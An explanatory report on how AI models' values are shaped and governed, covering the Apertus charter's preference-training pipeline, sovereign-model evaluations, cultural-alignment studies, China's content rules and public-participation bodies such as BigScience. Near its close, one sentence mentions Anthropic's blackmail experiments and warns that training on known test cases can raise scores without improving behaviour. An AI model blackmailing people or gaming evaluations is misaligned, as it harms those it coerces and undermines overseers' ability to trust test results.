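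In a second task, participants ranked the articles by importance and put knowledge and sound reasoning well ahead of everything else. Preventing harm and keeping humans in control also ranked high. Collective decision-making, the article with the most recognisably Swiss content, ranked lower, as did long-term thinking and resolving conflicts between values. This suggests that what participants most wanted from a chatbot wasn't especially Swiss. It doesn't mean that they rejected Swiss traditions, since people can value consensus in their own politics without wanting a chatbot to promote it.

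### How the charter reached the model

The charter played no part in pretraining. The models learned from 15 trillion tokens of text, mostly from the web and about 60% in English. The team removed toxic material and pages whose owners had opted out of AI training. It also identified Swiss sources but did not use them at this stage.

Next, the models learned from about 4.2 million example answers. Only 226, about one in 18,500, dealt with the charter. Almost 300,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The team filtered out names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" so that Apertus wouldn't pick up another model's style or misidentify its origins, but the advice in a conversation can carry values without mentioning a company. The 226 examples might still have had some effect, since Anthropic's researchers found that a small set of well-chosen examples can change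 a model's behaviour considerably.

The charter mattered most in the final stage, preference training, which went as follows:

1. Qwen3-32B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, sorted prompts by whether people's answers would depend on their ideology. After the team had added prompts from two other collections, 72,698 of about 453,000 prompts, or 16%, counted as controversial.
2. Five Llama and Qwen models wrote answers. For controversial prompts, they wrote some in the character of invented people and others in a character based on the charter. Apertus itself wrote ten more answers to each prompt.
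3. For controversial prompts, Qwen3-32B received the whole charter and scored each answer from 1 to 9. For everything else, a reward model built on Meta's Llama scored the answers without the charter.
4. The team trained Apertus to give answers like those with the highest scores.

Qwen had to reply with a number and no explanation, but the team used more than its single most likely number. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the team averaged the numbers by their probabilities. If Qwen gave a 60% chance to "7" and a 40% chance to "8", the score was

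0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4

The team then turned each score into a rank, because 7.4 might be excellent for one prompt and mediocre for another. It compared each answer with the ten that Apertus had written. An answer that beat eight of them got a *quantile reward* of 0.8.

A reward of 0.8 sounds high, but it wasn't enough to make an answer more likely. The training method aims for

p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) = exp(R/τ) / Z, where Z = τ(exp(1/τ) − 1)

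Here p₀(y|x) is the probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x* before this stage, p(y|x) is the target probability, R is the quantile reward, and τ sets how closely the model must stick to its old behaviour. The team reports an average τ of about 0.03. At that value, an answer that beats all ten references should become about 33 times as likely, while one that beats eight should become about 24 times less likely. An answer's probability should stay the same if its reward is close to 0.9. A model rarely reaches such targets exactly, but they show that the result depends heavily on how the judge ranks the best few answers, where differences in quality are small and the judge's own leanings could matter most.

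The team checked the judge by having Qwen3-32B make good answers steadily worse, with wrong facts, muddled structure or typing errors, and testing whether the scores ranked them correctly. This shows whether the judge can recognise a bad answer, but not whether Qwen judges neutrality or consensus as people in Bern or Lugano would. To test that, the team would need to have Swiss residents compare good answers that differ in their values and check whether the judge agreed with them.

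Sorting the prompts was also difficult. Qwen's labels matched those of volunteers from the two universities 73% of the time, and any two volunteers agreed on only 66% of items. Some mistakes are unavoidable when people disagree this much about what is controversial. But if Qwen classed the nurse's question as uncontroversial, the charter would have had no effect on the scores, and the Llama-based reward model would have determined which advice scored highest. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama lean towards words for individual achievement.

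Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, argues that a country should build its own models because "whoever trains the model decides its values and refusals". His team wrote the charter and designed the training, but used a foreign model to interpret the charter. Schlag also says that the team trained the model's behaviour without direct human feedback. The 2025 paper names only Qwen3-32B for interpreting the charter, whereas his 2026 slides mention a diversity of open-weight judges. Using several judges would reduce any one company's influence, but not the influence of leanings the judges share.

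Nobody has yet shown how much the charter changed Apertus's answers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the model's knowledge, reasoning, translation, memorisation and safety, but these tests can't show whether it would have given different advice without the charter. They came closest with a set of prompts that Qwen3-32B generated from the charter's principles on preventing harm, which they describe as more of a debugging log than a finished test.

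The team published its code, training data and intermediate versions of the model, so other researchers with enough computing power could test this by repeating the last stage of training with another country's charter and comparing the results. Few other models of this size would allow such an experiment.

### What changed in Apertus 1.5

The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It trained the smaller model on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger on another 2 trillion, improved the post-training, and added image and audio input and an optional reasoning mode. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) says the new version adheres more strongly to the charter, now called the Apertus Charter, but gives no figures. The model card, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, lists dozens of benchmarks, none of which measures adherence to the charter, and leaves the results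 to a later technical report. The official announcement, EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, doesn't mention the charter.

In 2025 the team said it would open the charter to revision by other institutions, communities and the public, but there is no sign that it had done so by the new release. The announcements mention a new name for the charter but no consultation. LM Studio's *apertus v1.5*, a version for people who run models on their own computers, comes with standing instructions that repeat the 2025 summary of the charter almost word for word. Schlag's slides from May 2026 still describe the charter as the team's current view of how AI models should behave.

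Anyone can read the charter, but the team has announced no formal way for the public to change it. The new name is arguably more accurate because it no longer implies that the principles belong to the Swiss public.

### Knowledge of Switzerland

The team also wrote a test called SwitzerlandQA, with 9,167 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages. They cover geography, history, social life, politics and insurance, and many draw on citizenship exams and official handbooks. Where the team lacked questions, it had OpenAI's GPT-4o write more from official material. These are the percentages of correct answers:

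| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Apertus 8B | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (China) | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Llama 70B (United States; version 3.1, then 3.3) | 68.6 | 74.3 |

Before post-training, the larger Apertus model scored lower on questions about Switzerland than a Chinese model of similar size, and slightly lower than the smaller Apertus model. After post-training, it scored higher than the other fully open models in the comparison but lower than Qwen2.5-72B and Llama. Qwen2.5-72B also scored higher on general knowledge (83% to 65%), so the gap on Swiss questions probably reflects overall ability. The Apertus team had also accepted limits on its data that many companies do not.

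These results are weak evidence about values, and a low score doesn't make Apertus's priorities less Swiss. Building the model locally had a clearer benefit for language. The team assembled almost 47,000 training examples in Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers and six main written varieties. A global company has little commercial reason to support the language.

### Homegrown models in other countries

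*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of sovereign models so far, compared ten models from the United States, France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Sweden. Apertus was not among them. The test used 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages, taken from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams.

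The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the best homegrown model in each language except English. The last column leaves out GPT-4o and shows the best foreign model in the same size class, which is a fairer comparison for small models.

| Language | Homegrown model | GPT-4o | Best other foreign model of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B: 85.3 | 81.7 | Mistral-123B: 67.9 |
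| French | Mistral-123B: 95.2 | 98.1 | Qwen2-72B and HyperClovaX: 90.5 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX: 71.7 | 87.6 | Mistral-123B: 57.2 |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B: 45.8 | 72.7 | Qwen2-7B: 47.6 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B: 61.4 | 95.1 | Llama 3 8B: 62.4 |

GPT-4o beat the homegrown model in every language except Chinese, but the Chinese, French and Korean models did well against foreign models of similar size. The two that did badly, Typhoon and Nordic-Llama, are versions of Meta's Llama with extra local training. On this test, neither did better than the original Llama in its own region's language. Typhoon got 45.8% of the Thai questions right and Llama got 47.1%.

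Exam questions can't show whether advice suits local people, so Chae and colleagues also had 15 native speakers rate written answers to questions about customs, taboos and everyday manners. They rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced them. GPT-4o scored 5.0 for fit with Norwegian norms, the original Llama 2.9 and Nordic-Llama 1.8. Nordic-Llama also scored only 1.3 for fluency, so the raters may partly have been reacting to bad Norwegian. Its developers are also Swedish, so Norwegian norms are an imperfect test of whether the model reflects the values of the place where it was built.

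The Korean results were more encouraging for local models. GPT-4o's answers to questions fit Korean norms better than HyperClovaX's (4.8 to 4.3), but HyperClovaX did better at continuing a passage from a Korean novel (4.7 to 4.3). There were only two or three raters per language on average, so differences this small are weak evidence either way.

Typhoon and Nordic-Llama were also considerably easier than the original Llama to prompt into giving harmful answers. Their developers had changed the models' behaviour in a way that few Thai or Nordic users would have wanted. A local project that adapts a foreign model therefore has to check what its training has weakened as well as what it has added.

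These ratings come closer than exam scores to measuring values, but they mostly show whether a model understands and respects customs. Re³Culture compared models with people's own priorities, and there too, regional models such as SEA-LION matched their communities poorly by default.

### American and Chinese models

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, February 2026) seems to give the clearest support for the idea that models reflect their developers' countries. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 from the United States, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 from China. They asked each model, in English and in Chinese, whether it agreed with 281 statements from an online debating site.

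Each statement counted towards one or more of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. Someone who agrees that "Unpaid internships should be banned", for instance, is probably less willing to accept unequal power. The American models tended to agree with that statement and the Chinese ones to disagree. The groups also disagreed over whether everyone should have the right to decide when and how to die, which the American models supported. On all six dimensions, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do in Hofstede's data. Changing the prompt's language mostly made no statistically significant difference. Negru and colleagues conclude that models reflect the values of the countries where they are developed.

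The headline comparison, however, includes only the statements on which the two groups gave different answers. This is a reasonable way to see the direction of the disagreements, but it leaves out how often the groups agreed and makes the countries look further apart than they were.

The paper also gives each model's average on all the relevant statements, on a scale from −2 to +2, and these averages tell a different story. With each model answering in its home language, the average gaps across the six dimensions work out as follows:

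| Comparison | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Two models from the same country | 0.44 |
| An American and a Chinese model | 0.31 |
| The same model in English and Chinese | 0.17 |

A model was typically closer to one from the other country than to the other model from its own. On acceptance of unequal power, GPT-4.1 (US) scored −0.10 and Qwen (China) −0.04, while Llama (US) scored −0.52 and DeepSeek (China) −0.43. Negru and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek often departs from the Chinese pattern and suggest that its developers may have had international users in mind. With only two models per country, one unusual model can greatly change a national average.

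The labels are another weakness, because the four models under test also decided which dimension each statement belonged to and what agreement with it meant. In a sample of 56 statements, human annotators accepted about 95% of the models' decisions on relevance, but they often disagreed with each other about the scores. The translations came from Google Translate, and no Chinese speaker checked them.

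The study supports the finding that the choice of model matters more than the language of the question, but it provides much weaker evidence that the developer's country matters. In Haslett and colleagues' larger comparison, models from both countries answered more like Americans. GYROval's results suggest that the role a model plays can also matter a good deal.

### What could cause a national difference

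Even a reliable difference between Chinese and American models would not show what caused it. Negru and colleagues suspect post-training, because they think the web is too large and varied for developers to have manipulated much of the pretraining text. But pretraining text can shape a model's values even if nobody manipulated it, because some groups write more of it than others.

Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, favour that explanation. They gave 200 dilemmas, scenarios and unfinished sentences to GPT-4 and a Chinese model, and found that GPT-4 leaned towards the individual and the Chinese model towards the group. Their evidence is too weak to settle the matter, because they asked each question only once and the two finished models differed in post-training as well as training text. They also name Baidu's ERNIE Bot in their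 summary but leave the choice of Chinese model open in their methods.

The possible causes should leave different traces:

| Cause | Pattern to expect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The difference is already there in the base models | Base models do pass on leanings, but the clearest case is between Llama and Gemma, both American |
| Annotators and example answers | The difference appears during post-training, in everyday advice as well as politics | Example answers can shift a model's opinions, but no study has isolated annotators' nationality |
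| Law | Companies in one country show the same pattern, mainly on regulated topics | Chinese models' refusals fit this; the gap between DeepSeek and Qwen on ordinary values does not |
| Company policy | Companies in the same country differ | The gaps between DeepSeek and Qwen, and between GPT and Llama, fit this, but differences in text could also explain them |

Researchers would need to test the same model before and after each stage of training to separate these causes, then change one thing at a time. For example, they could have Swiss and Chinese annotators rank the same answers, then train two otherwise identical models, one on each group's rankings.

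Models can also pick up values from foreign models during training. Apertus, a Swiss model, learned partly from answers written by American and Chinese models, with a Chinese model as the judge. If other developers do the same, a model's country of origin will become an even less reliable guide to where its values came from.

### China's content rules

Law has the clearest effect of the four. Since August 2023, China has required the content of public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets a test for part of this requirement. The developer prepares one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

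The refusals that Ito and Takaguchi measured in 2025 fit these rules. So do the results of the 2026 experiment with matched requests, in which Chinese models refused more often when a request concerned China. The versions of Qwen that Japanese companies adapted had lost most of this reticence, so the models were capable of answering.

Neither of these studies compared a model before and after the rules took effect, so they can't show how much of the reticence is required by law and how much comes from companies' caution. An official list of forbidden questions gives a company good reason to refuse anything similar. But the refusals centre on the subjects the government censors, and a difference in general ability or writing style would not produce that pattern, so this is strong evidence that a government can change how models behave.

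Chinese companies comply with the state's content rules because the authorities can keep a chatbot off the market. The people who use the chatbot don't choose the forbidden questions and can't appeal against a refusal. The state decides, so residents rank no higher than "informed" on the scale adapted from Arnstein's ladder of participation. The Chinese case therefore shows how state enforcement can shape a model, but not whether a community could do the same or whether public participation improves a model.

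The pass mark may also help explain why the rules seem to have affected what Chinese models refuse more than the priorities they show in value surveys. "Core socialist values" also describes priorities, but is much harder to turn into a test. For the same reason, a general charter might have less effect than its writers hope.

A community could use a pass mark without copying the censorship. Swiss residents might write a few hundred cases in which consensus or local decision-making should affect the advice, judge the answers themselves, and set a minimum score for each new version of Apertus. The score would bind the developers only if residents also had the right to hold back a version that failed, which they currently lack.

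## Who takes part, and whose views count

If Swiss residents wrote test cases for Apertus, the results would depend on which residents took part. Every public input process has this problem. Organisers decide whom to invite and what to ask, then edit the answers, and a view can be left out at any of these steps.

### The participants

The table compares participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises with those in PRISM, a research dataset that documents its participants unusually well. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the answers.

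| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,002 | About 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Place | United States | 19 countries, with about a third of participants in the United States | People born in 75 countries, including samples of 300 each from the UK and the US |
| Recruitment | Survey company, with quotas for age, gender, income and geography | Method not stated | Prolific, a website for paid research, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity in the UK and US |
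| Language | English | Prompts in English, explanations in participants' own languages | English |
| Pay | Not stated | Not stated | £9 an hour |
| Screened out | People unfamiliar with generative AI | People who don't read English | People who don't speak English |
| Starting material | Researchers wrote 21 statements | OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers | Participants wrote their own prompts |

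According to an appendix to Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues invited only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read a news article about it in the past four months. They assumed this filter wouldn't bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But about four in ten hadn't, and many of those who had would have failed one of the two screening questions.

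Quotas for age and income don't correct for how familiar participants are with AI. A retired farmer who follows AI news counts towards the quota for his age group, but he may want different things from a chatbot than neighbours who have never heard of chatbots. The researchers had no quota for race because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. They also had no quota for disability, although access for disabled people became one of the public's most distinctive principles.

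OpenAI acknowledges that requiring participants to read English biased its sample. The requirement must have excluded many people in countries such as Mexico and Chile. It was avoidable, since Zhang and colleagues collected most of their comparisons in French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

### What a thousand people can show

Statisticians describe the precision of a survey by its margin of error. If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people gives a certain answer, the margin is

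1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In about 95% of random samples, the result falls within the margin of error of the true figure. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split. About 143 people gave usable answers in the survey on the Apertus charter, so the margin for an even split would be 8 percentage points. For 1,002 people, it would be 3 points.

Neither sample was random, so these figures are a best case. They account for chance variation in who was selected, but not for people who had no chance of being selected. If a filter removes everyone who hasn't heard of ChatGPT, a larger sample will still miss them. Taiwan's assembly on online fraud came closer to a random sample because it began with 200,000 random phone numbers, but its participants still came from the people who volunteered.

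The 3-point margin of error also makes Collective Constitutional AI look more precise than it was, because participants voted on only some of the statements. They cast 38,252 votes on 275 statements, an average of about 139 per statement, so the margin of error for a typical statement was about 8 points. If the two opinion groups were equal in size, each group's agreement was measured from about 70 votes. A statement that 85% of each group truly supported could easily score anywhere from 0.62 to 0.82 on group-aware consensus, the measure the researchers used to select statements. The cut-off was 0.723 and the median statement scored 0.70, so chance probably determined which of many statements with similar support were selected.

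Random samples represent small groups less well. A group that makes up 1% of the population supplies about ten people in a random sample of 1,000. If all ten reject a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still gets 99% support. Ten people are also too few to show reliably what the group thinks, since the margin of error for the group alone is about 31 percentage points. A random sample of 143 has a 24% chance of including no one from the group. Switzerland has about 60,000 Romansh speakers in a population of around nine million, so a sample of that size would include about one on average.

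### How much the choice of people matters

Kirk and colleagues tested whether feedback from different people would lead to different choices of model. The rankings differed somewhat depending on where participants lived. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Part of this variation is noise, because random groups of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

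The subjects people raised also varied by region and age. Participants in the United States asked about abortion more often than those in any other region, and older people asked more about elections and travel. A company that writes all the prompts itself doesn't learn what people would have asked.

In another test, the researchers let panels of participants choose one model for everyone and checked how well it suited other people. Panels of 10 were more likely than panels of 100 to choose a model that people rated poorly. All-male panels in the United States tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white Americans chose models that did better for the US population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white. Reporting only average satisfaction would make this look like a success.

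American participants chose even the most popular model's answer only 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others. Participants across PRISM also disagreed about whether a model should reflect their values. They rated the importance of this at 54 out of 100 on average, with a wide spread, while factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89.

These results come from models from 2023, and features such as formatting and refusals explain some of the ratings. The results may also understate how much people differ. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer dataset on values, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries, and Kirk and colleagues describe their own sample as disproportionately white, Western and educated.

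### How much influence participants get

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 papers on projects that involved outsiders in designing many kinds of AI system, and interviewed 12 of the researchers. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Every project let participants shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself, for example by discussing what it should optimise. None let them decide against using AI. Of the 68 projects that collected preferences or values through methods such as surveys and interviews, 57 did so only once.

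One interviewee described a common way of recruiting as "just talk to some of your friends". Another regretted starting with the people who were easiest to contact, because the project had left out the groups it hoped to benefit.

Mushkani's catalogue of 131 projects is more encouraging. Communities led 39, the largest category, and only six were public consultations. But the catalogue leaves out projects that gave participants no influence over decisions, so it can't show how common such influence is. About half the projects were in North America or Europe, partly because of the languages used in the search.

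Groves, Peppin and colleagues (*Going public*, 2023) interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They concluded that participation gave the public no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies. When companies did consult outsiders, they usually asked subject experts rather than ordinary people. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, and complained that colleagues might call a product fair just because a few Black participants had approved it.

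Both of those stories come from the same person at one large company, and all the interviews predate the exercises that Anthropic and OpenAI published. But Groves and colleagues chose many of their interviewees for their interest in participation or responsible AI, so participation may ordinarily have been even more limited. They also found that companies had little incentive to publish what they did, so the published exercises could be better than the unpublished ones.

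Newer research suggests that recruitment remains a problem even when researchers have good intentions. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined 37 projects and interviewed five researchers. All five relied heavily on personal networks. Working through a trusted charity or campaign group helped them reach people who had good reason to distrust a university. But one interviewee warned that recruiting through familiar contacts means "talking to the same people with the same interests". Another had left out an affected group because ethics approval and other practical obstacles might have added years to the study. Many of the 37 projects didn't document their recruitment well enough for others to judge it.

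### Self-selection in open communities

A community that anyone can join doesn't depend on a project leader's contacts for members, but a few people often do most of the work. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that BigScience, the volunteer collaboration that trained the language model BLOOM, had over 1,200 registered participants. Only 24 answered the closing survey, according to *BigScience* (2022). The other 98% may have contributed a great deal, but the survey provides little evidence of what they thought of the project.

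Contributions are easier to measure in Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' speech recordings. *Neyshekar* (2026), which introduces a separate set of Persian recordings, counts 4,338 contributors to the Persian part of Common Voice. Of these, 27 recorded half the hours, and 64% recorded less than a minute each. For Pashto, *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.94 among 6,654 speakers. On this measure of inequality, 0 means that everyone contributed equally and 1 means that one person contributed everything.

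People who write example answers for post-training can shift a model's opinions, whereas people who read sentences aloud for a speech system affect the accents it can recognise more than its values. *Aya Dataset* (2024) describes a collection of prompts and answers that volunteers wrote or corrected in many languages. In each of 12 languages, five or fewer volunteers supplied all the examples. Zulu and Sindhi had one volunteer each. A model that learned to give advice in Zulu from these examples would learn one person's idea of a good answer.

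Paid participants drop out too. Hitzig and colleagues got 685 of the roughly 1,000 original participants in OpenAI's survey to return for the follow-up. If the people who returned liked chatbots more than those who dropped out, the follow-up would make the original results look more reliable than they were.

### From a participant's words to a rule

Editing can remove views that recruitment let in. One participant in Collective Constitutional AI proposed that "The AI should never provide misinformation." Here is what happened to that statement, and to some others along the way:

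1. **Writing.** The participant had to pass the familiarity filter and cast the required votes before adding a statement.
2. **Moderation.** The statement was among the 275 that the researchers kept.
3. **Voting.** The statement scored above the cut-off for group-aware consensus. One of the researchers' own starting statements, about respecting non-Western perspectives, did not make it into the constitution.
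4. **Merging.** The researchers grouped the statement with 12 others on accuracy and honesty. They combined several of these but left this one alone. Elsewhere, a participant wanted the AI to "present a warning" against relying on it as the only source. After merging, the principle merely encouraged users to look at other sources.
5. **Rewording.** The statement appears to have become "Choose the response that is least intended to provide misinformation."
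6. **Company decision.** Anthropic used the principle to train its experimental model but isn't known to have carried it over to Claude.

Rewording changed the meaning in two ways. The participant wanted an absolute rule, but training compares two answers, so the principle can only favour the better one, even if both contain false claims. The word "intended" also makes the 
principle more about whether an answer was meant to mislead than whether it is true. Huang and colleagues tried to change the wording as little as possible, and most of their other principles are closer to the originals.

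The loss of the statement on non-Western perspectives is more serious. Anthropic's constitution had four principles about not offending or harming people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures, and the public constitution has none. The public constitution does ask the model to accept people of all races and religions, so the American participants weren't hostile to outsiders, but they were deciding how a chatbot should treat people who had no vote.

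The researchers' starting statements may also have mattered more than they thought. They thought these statements were unlikely to have materially affected the result, because there were eventually 275 statements in total. But the two statements they use to illustrate public disagreement, one favouring the collective good and the other individual liberty, came word for word from their own list, so participants might never have raised the question themselves.

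OpenAI decided much of what its survey would cover before anyone took part. It built the prompts around a dozen parts of its Model Spec that it thought people could reasonably dispute. Participants' own criteria for a good answer applied only to those prompts, and Hitzig and colleagues left out many of these criteria when they made the short version of their dataset. For the prompt on polygyny in Senegal, for example, the short version kept a request for simple analogies but left out the request to explain the Islamic context.

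*The urban right to AI* warns that organisations can pick the input they like while keeping control of the agenda, and recommends recording disputes instead of suppressing them. Organisations would also catch some of these changes if they showed participants the final wording and asked whether it was what they meant, which OpenAI did not do.

### A cross-section or the people most affected

Careful recruitment and editing don't settle whether organisers should look for a cross-section of the public or for the people a model affects most.

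The case for a cross-section rests on political equality. Huang and colleagues defend their process as fair partly because every participant had the same ability to propose statements and vote. Random selection also prevents organisers from picking their friends and makes it hard for a well-organised group to take over. The PRISM experiments give some support for using a cross-section, since large representative panels mostly chose better models than small or all-male ones. However, the result for white panels shows that the choice that is best on average can still be worse for a minority.

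*Participatory AI* reviews the view that the people most affected should be at the centre. Its supporters argue that these people have more at stake and know things that others don't. For example, *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) cites a global survey in which participants worried that AI would misinterpret sacred texts. It recommends that community leaders, such as local religious scholars in the United Arab Emirates, put together the tests for such errors. A random sample of a thousand residents would include few scholars, and most of the others couldn't tell whether an interpretation was sound.

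Someone has to choose which leaders take part, and a scholar may not speak for the women or young people in a congregation. Re³Culture, a dataset on values in four Asian countries, found that demographic groups within a culture differed almost as much as the cultures themselves. It is also hard to say who is most affected by a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

On the imaginary island of Tamsey, someone who favours a cross-section of the public would invite 1,000 randomly chosen islanders to decide how a chatbot should advise people like the nurse whose father has had a stroke. They would probably choose an approach most people could accept, such as asking what the family has agreed. Someone who favours the people most affected would hold several meetings with a group of perhaps 50 nurses, eldest children, ageing parents and islanders working abroad. This group might want the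 chatbot to start by finding out what care is available, because they know how often families overlook it. Or they might not agree, since a job overseas affects the nurse and her father in opposite ways.

Organisers can solve the numerical part of this conflict. They could recruit 1,000 people at random, then add a random sample of 200 disabled people. They would weight disabled people's answers in the overall result to match their share of the population, and also publish that group's answers separately. With 200 people, the margin of error for the group would be about 7 percentage points.

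AI might make it cheaper to hear from more people. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) tests a process in which an AI agent interviews someone and then represents that person in a discussion. The other agents in the discussion play members of the public, governments and companies. The process could include people who can't spare a weekend for an assembly. But participants would need to check what their agents had said for them, especially because the models in the Re³Culture study imitated younger adults better than older ones.

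Using larger samples or AI agents doesn't settle whose view should prevail when the majority and an affected group disagree. Someone who favors the cross-section would let the overall vote stand, perhaps within limits set by human rights, while someone who favors the most affected would give disabled users the final say on accessibility, or at least a veto. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public involvement in AI governance, calls for both community assemblies and global citizen deliberation. This could work if the global body set the defaults for all users and communities decided the matters that mainly affect them. On Tamsey, though, the nurse's family and the rest of the island might disagree about whom her decision mainly affects.

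## Do the governing bodies last and keep their power?

An organiser can recruit people carefully, record accurately what they want, and never contact them again, while the developer keeps changing the model. A community that had a say in one version may have none in the next, so it matters what remains after a consultation or volunteer project ends.

### What continued oversight needs

To keep its say over a model, a community needs roughly five things:

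1. A standing body that exists between consultations, replaces its members by a known rule, and can meet without an invitation from the developer.
2. A right to information, so that the body learns what has changed in the training text, the rulebook or the judge model before a new version comes out.
3. A say over each new version, ideally including the right to hold one back.
4. Money that the developer can't cut off.
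5. A way to enforce decisions, such as a contract, a law, a seat on the company's board, or control of the computers that run the model.

A governing body that lacks one power can lose much of the benefit of its others. Suppose an island's council can veto new versions of the island's chatbot. If the council has no right to test a new version first, it has to rely on the company's public claims when it votes. If it can test the chatbot but not veto it, it can only complain, which might work if the company cares about the island's opinion.

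The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* describes several ways to build such powers into an AI company. A council of experts and members of the public, whose membership rotates, could hold a seat on the board or work under a contract, as Meta's Oversight Board does. Its decisions might or might not be binding. An outside organisation could hold a "golden share", which would let it stop the company from breaking its mission in specified ways. The company's parent could also be a trust with a fixed purpose, like the one that holds all the voting stock in the clothing company Patagonia.

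The Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges that investors are wary of such trusts, and that a company may be unable to change without upsetting powerful shareholders if it waits too long. No leading AI company is known to have given a public body any of these powers over a model's values. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors of the company and is meant to put humanity's interests ahead of shareholders' returns, but the public doesn't choose the trustees.

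Independent money may be the hardest of the five to find. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) draws lessons from the end of a free Google service that scored online comments for toxicity. It recommends that several institutions share the cost of a replacement, so that the work slows down but doesn't stop if one withdraws. It acknowledges that nobody has found a lasting way to do this, because grants run out long before the need for maintenance does. Oversight bodies have a further problem, because their most likely funder is often the company they oversee.

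### Why models are hard to oversee

A company can replace a model before a community has finished reviewing it. Suppose the company that supplies Tamsey's chatbot replaces the model every four months, and a consultation takes nine months from recruitment to final report. By the time the islanders give their advice, the company will have replaced the model twice.

A standing council could check a new version of the model within days if islanders had already written a few hundred test cases and agreed on what good advice looks like. The council would have to keep some cases secret and write new ones regularly. Otherwise the developer could train the model on them, and Anthropic's blackmail experiments suggest that such training can improve a test score without improving behaviour elsewhere.

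Users of open models also move on quickly. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open projects and on earlier research about the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On that site, 1% of models account for 99% of downloads, and people use a new model intensively for a while before leaving for a newer one. They tend to ask for documentation and support rather than help improve the model. Communities that develop open-source software usually form around one stable program and have years to work out how to govern it. If a community takes two years to agree on rules for a language model, hardly anyone may still be using the model by then.

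Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. The developer can release a better version but can't make anyone switch to it, so a council's veto would only work before release. READ-COOP, the handwriting cooperative, keeps its weights private, so it could withdraw a bad model at any time.

This also gives users some protection. Islanders could keep running the old version if Tamsey's developer dropped a rule they valued. But most people don't have the hardware, and *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) warns that they mostly depend on commercial hosts whose services may not last and terms can change.

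### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience, the volunteer collaboration that trained the language model BLOOM, gave participants an unusual amount of power for about a year and a half. It grew out of talks between Hugging Face and two organisations responsible for the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. According to *BigScience*, an account by some of the organisers, volunteers formed 30 working groups on subjects ranging from engineering to law. They made decisions by consensus, addressing the concerns of everyone directly affected or with relevant expertise before going ahead. More than 1,200 people registered, and the organisers could trace direct contributions to the released work from 365 of them.

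The members also wrote an ethical charter that treated some values, such as inclusivity, as permanent and others, such as working across disciplines, as means that members could replace. They discussed drafts in meetings and in written comments, then adopted the final version through a questionnaire. The questionnaire reached people who had no time for meetings but left less room to argue about individual points.

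*Stronger Together* (2023) explains how the charter was supposed to influence what people did with BLOOM. The charter set out the project's values, a licence turned them into legal conditions, and a document called a model card gave users technical information. The licence lets people download and adapt the model but forbids certain uses, such as giving medical advice or predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on an adapted version has to pass on the restrictions too.

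In practice, deadlines limited what BigScience's members could decide. The organisers thought volunteers should settle how to govern the data before collecting it, but the supercomputer was available only at fixed times, so the groups had to do much of this work at the same time. When consensus was too slow for a deadline, Hugging Face often provided staff to solve the problem, and two of its employees managed the project. The company therefore had more influence than the project's rules suggest, and the organisers doubt that BigScience would have achieved as much without its help.

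BigScience also never became a legal entity. This made it easier for people with jobs at technology companies to volunteer, because they often didn't need formal permission. But the project couldn't pay contributors or buy licences for text, and it had no organisation to carry on after the volunteers left.

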